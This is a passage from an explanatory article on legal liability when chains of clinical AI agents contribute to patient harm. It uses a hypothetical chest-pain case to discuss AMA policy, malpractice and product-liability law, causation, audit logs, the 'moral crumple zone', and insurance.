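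The AMA also opposes licensing AI as a physician (*Who can be licensed as a physician?*). If AI is unlicensed, a medical board can suspend a doctor's licence after an error, but the agent that proposed the action has no licence to suspend.

An AMA brief on liability followed on 29 October, according to *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?* (Muoio, 2026). The brief gives physicians, developers and healthcare organisations distinct responsibilities. It argues that physicians shouldn't be expected to protect patients from harm by AI when they don't control much of its development and deployment, according to *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026). *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the brief also targets indemnification clauses, in which one party to a contract promises to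 cover the other's losses. Under such a clause, a hospital may end up paying for a developer's mistake.

In November, the AMA turned to legislation. As Bettelheim describes the policy, each party would have a different part:

- **Physicians** would have legal protection when a product injures a patient although they used it as intended.
- **Developers** would have to disclose their products' limitations and performance data and carry adequate liability insurance.
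- **Hospitals, insurers and other organisations** would be responsible for harmful errors if they required the use of a specific product.

The protection for physicians is weaker than it looks because the developer usually defines "as intended". KevinMD (2026), a site where clinicians publish opinion pieces, describes vendors' terms of service as in effect listing the checks, documentation habits and supervision steps expected of a clinician. Most clinicians click past these terms. If the terms for Ruth's agents tell the doctor to verify every summary against the transcript, a doctor who didn't do so hasn't used the product as intended and loses the protection when they need it.

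A hospital could also get around the rule on required use by making the agents optional in its written policy and then staffing the department so thinly that nobody can manage without them. A law would have to define "required" by working conditions as well as written policy.

The AMA presents clear accountability as a way to protect patients. It may well be one, but the AMA speaks for the doctors who would otherwise be sued, and other groups' positions also follow their interests. Hospitals generally want developers to monitor the systems, while developers' contracts assign responsibility to the doctor. According to Healthcare Brew (2025), the Federation of State Medical Boards suggested in April 2024 that its member boards, which license and discipline doctors, hold clinicians responsible for errors made with AI. The federation reasoned that AI is a tool like any other.

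An earlier AMA policy, quoted by Nashville Medical News, would place liability on whoever is best placed to know the system's risks and prevent the harm. This principle is better than any of the positions above. Suppose Ruth's hospital sees 10,000 patients with chest pain a year. Reading each transcript for three minutes would take doctors 500 hours a year, while adding a question to the intake template about how the pain began might take 20 hours once. By this principle, most of the liability for the missing detail belongs to whoever controls the template. But the doctor at the bedside can also be liable if the template works and the patient is visibly grey and frightened, because the doctor is then best placed to stop the heparin.

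### Ruth's case in court

Suppose Ruth does have a torn aorta. The treatment agent based its heparin order on the diagnosis agent's mistake, and the doctor approved the order after 40 seconds. Ruth bleeds and survives with permanent brain damage. The hospital bought the intake agent from one company and the other agents from a second, and its own staff wrote the intake template. Ruth sues all of them in a US state court.

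The patient has to prove that the doctor was negligent, meaning that the doctor fell below the standard of a competent professional and that this caused her injury. Her lawyer would argue that a competent doctor asks how chest pain began before giving a drug that could kill a patient with a dissection. The doctor would answer that the summary looked complete, that the screen didn't show the transcript, and that every colleague works the same way. The last argument is weak. *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, a guide from NSO, which provides malpractice insurance for nurses, quotes a 2024 statement of the law by the American Law Institute, under which it is no defence "that many other providers render similarly deficient care". A court can therefore find a whole department's practice deficient if everyone in it signs orders in 40 seconds.

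Ruth can bring a claim against the hospital on two grounds. A hospital is usually liable for its employees' negligence, and it can also be negligent itself by choosing an unsuitable system, writing a poor template or leaving too little time for review. The hospital would reply that it trained the doctor, gave them access to the transcript and left the decision to them. If the doctor works for an outside staffing company, as many US emergency doctors do, the hospital may also deny that it is liable for the doctor's negligence.

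Against the two companies, Ruth would use product liability and claim that their software had a defective design or lacked a necessary warning. Her lawyer would point to a safer design that was available, such as a link from each finding to the transcript. The companies have several replies:

- Software is a service, so product liability doesn't apply. US courts have not settled this.
- They warned the doctor, which is often enough to meet a manufacturer's duty to warn about a drug or device.
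- The contract left medical decisions to clinicians. This worked for the developer of a heart screening tool in a wrongful death case in Alabama that Bettelheim describes.
- Their own agent did its part correctly.

A multi-agent system makes the last reply much stronger. The intake company says its agent filled in the hospital's template faithfully. The second company says its diagnosis agent ranked the causes sensibly for the summary it received, and that the heparin dose was right for that diagnosis. US law often protects the supplier of a sound component from liability for a product that somebody else assembled badly. If both defenses succeed, responsibility falls on whoever connected the agents, here the hospital. A hospital that builds its own chain from several vendors' agents may therefore be taking on a manufacturer's risk without realizing it.

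Xie and colleagues describe the general problem as attribution, since errors can pass through several agents until nobody can trace the harm to a single component or person. Ruth would have an easier case in Europe, where a revised EU directive on product liability treats software as a product. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, although each country has to write it into national law. Under the directive, a court can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the company refuses or if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

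Even with good evidence of carelessness, Ruth has to show that it caused her injury. Suppose that a doctor who read the transcript would have noticed the tearing pain with 80% probability, that the scan and surgery would then have happened in time with 80% probability, and that surgery would have prevented the brain damage with 75% probability. Each step is likely, but all three together have a probability of

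0.8 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.48

Civil courts usually require proof that the mistake more likely than not caused the harm. On these figures, Ruth could prove that the doctor was careless and still lose. Some US states allow a patient to recover part of the damages for a lost chance, which suits such cases better. Longer chains of agents make the problem worse because defendants can dispute each additional step between the mistake and the harm.

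Parties can't yet predict much about who will answer for an action an agent proposed. A legal expert quoted by Medical Brief expects inconsistent decisions early on and says the uncertainty raises costs for everyone involved.

### The records that would decide it

Most of these arguments turn on facts that only the system's logs can establish:

| Record | What it would settle |
|---|---|
| Which agent took each step, and who supplied it | Whose software left out the tearing pain |
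| What each agent received | Whether the diagnosis agent had the transcript or only the summary |
| Versions of the models, instructions and template | Whether a company or the hospital had changed something, and when |
| Dissent and earlier drafts | Whether any agent had ranked dissection higher, and why that disappeared |
| What the screen showed, and for how long | What the doctor could have known before signing |
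| The doctor's other work at that time | Whether 40 seconds was the doctor's choice |

A record of the agents' disagreement could change the case, because without one everybody can say that the agents agreed. If an earlier draft had ranked dissection second and recommended a scan, the companies could no longer say that the summary made the error unavoidable. Ruth's lawyer would ask who had designed the final screen to leave that draft out.

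Time spent on review needs more careful interpretation. A court that sees only that a doctor reviewed an order for 40 seconds will probably blame the doctor. But if the same log shows that the median for the hospital's doctors is also 40 seconds, the hospital has known for months how little review orders were getting. Doctors who know they are being timed may also leave the screen open while they do something else, so review times should be presented with evidence of what the doctors opened and changed.

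Xie and colleagues found proposals to record the agents' messages in plain language, so that people can read the audit trail, and to protect logs with cryptography, so that nobody can alter them after an accident. Both would help, although a message may not show why the model produced it. Rerunning the case is a poor substitute for a log because the vendor may have replaced the model, and even the same model can give a different answer the second time.

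Hospitals also have to keep the logs until any dispute is over. The EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically, but the minimum retention period for the logs is six months. Patients often have two years or more to bring a malpractice claim, and may not learn for months that an agent took part in their care. A hospital that deletes its logs after six months could destroy evidence that would have cleared its doctor.

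### The moral crumple zone

Such cases tend to end in what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can protect the technology's reputation in a similar way, by taking the blame for a failure despite having had limited control over what the system did.

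One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open and let out cooling water. A control panel light showed only that the system had signaled the valve to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve was closed. Early accounts blamed them. Another case is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. They made serious mistakes, but the automation had left them little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, and they had to take over when the situation was most confusing.

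Ruth's doctor is in a similar position to the operators with the misleading light. The summary showed that the intake agent had finished the interview, and the doctor took that to mean the interview had found nothing else. Xie and colleagues cite research on human-AI teams which suggests that the operators may even blame themselves. People in these teams tended to accept responsibility for failures, while credit for successes went to the system as a whole.

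Elish chose accidents that illustrate the idea, so they don't prove that the nearest human usually takes the blame unfairly. Nobody has counted how often courts or hospitals unfairly blame clinicians after an error involving AI. Bettelheim quotes Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, who sees courts around the country concluding that companies are responsible for what their AI systems do.

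The medical boards' position has serious arguments behind it. A patient who is harmed needs someone who will explain what happened, correct the treatment and remain reachable afterward. If several parties share the responsibility, each may wait for another to act. A doctor who knows their name is on the order also has a reason to review it. A licensing board can stop a dangerous doctor within weeks, while a lawsuit against a software company may take years.

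That argument supports naming a responsible clinician, but it doesn't require the clinician to be penalized for every error. Ruth's doctor can owe her an explanation and a correction whatever caused the mistake. Discipline or damages should depend on what the doctor could have known and done. For each workflow, a hospital could name in writing, before an accident, one person who responds to the patient and another who answers for the workflow's design. Most consent forms and order screens don't name the second person. Without that name, an investigation starts with the doctor who signed and may not go on to examine the design.

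### Who pays, and with whose insurance

Suppose a jury values Ruth's injury at $4 million and assigns 20% of the fault to the doctor, 30% to the hospital and 50% to the two companies. What everyone finally pays depends on the state's rules and on the contracts:

| Situation | Doctor pays | Hospital pays | Companies pay | Ruth receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each pays its own share | $0.8m | $1.2m | $2m | $4m |
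| The same, but the companies are bankrupt | $0.8m | $1.2m | Nothing | $2m |
| The companies are bankrupt and the hospital must cover their share | $0.8m | $3.2m | Nothing | $4m |
| The hospital has agreed to indemnify the companies | $0.8m | $3.2m | Nothing | $4m |

Shared liability fits the facts best, but it leaves the patient to prove each party's share and to bear the loss if one can't pay. The last two rows look the same to Ruth, but in the last one the companies could have paid, and the parties that can repair the software for every hospital have lost a reason to do so. That is the best argument for the AMA's campaign against indemnification clauses. Hospitals can also resist these clauses when they negotiate each contract, but according to *AI Service Agreements in Health Care*, a guide by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, vendors are likely to resist making broad promises to indemnify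 hospitals. A small hospital probably has little power to insist.

Organisational liability would make the hospital pay first and then recover money from the companies or, in rare cases, from the doctor. This is practical for chains of agents because Ruth knows which hospital treated her, but can't be expected to know which company's agent shortened her story. The hospital also controls the template, the staffing and the logs. But it would have to pay for hidden defects until it could prove them, and hospitals that can't afford to test systems might avoid even useful ones.

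Developer liability puts the cost on the party that knows the model best and can protect patients everywhere with one repair. It works less well for errors caused by local choices, such as Ruth's template. It seems most suitable at A3 and above, where no clinician approves the individual action. The earlier AMA policy similarly says that developers of autonomous clinical systems must accept liability for system failure or misdiagnosis.

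Doctronic appears to accept some of this responsibility. The company says it has malpractice insurance that covers its AI and holds it to the same level of responsibility as a doctor. But Stanford Law School points out that Doctronic's terms of service disclaim liability for the system. That disclaimer could undermine the coverage, because a liability insurer normally pays only if the insured company is legally responsible. If a court enforced the disclaimer, a patient who bled after a wrong refill might get nothing from the policy. A court might refuse to enforce it, since some US courts have struck down agreements in which patients gave up the right to sue for negligent care. Utah could remove the doubt by requiring companies in such pilots not to disclaim liability for the prescriptions their AI issues.

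Insurance for AI decisions is still at an early stage. Medical Economics (2025) reported in October that some insurers were cautiously adding special terms, called riders, to the policies of practices that rely on AI. Doctors should check whether a rider adds or removes cover.

Agents also pose a problem for insurers because one error can harm many patients, whereas a doctor's mistakes mostly happen one at a time. A common US malpractice policy pays up to $1 million per claim and $3 million a year. If a faulty template harms 30 patients before anyone notices, and each claim is worth $1 million, the losses come to $30 million, ten times the yearly limit. The compulsory cover that the AMA wants for developers would have to allow for many claims from one error. An insurer that offers it will probably want to see version histories, audit results and review times before setting a price, and could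 refuse to cover a company that doesn't keep them.
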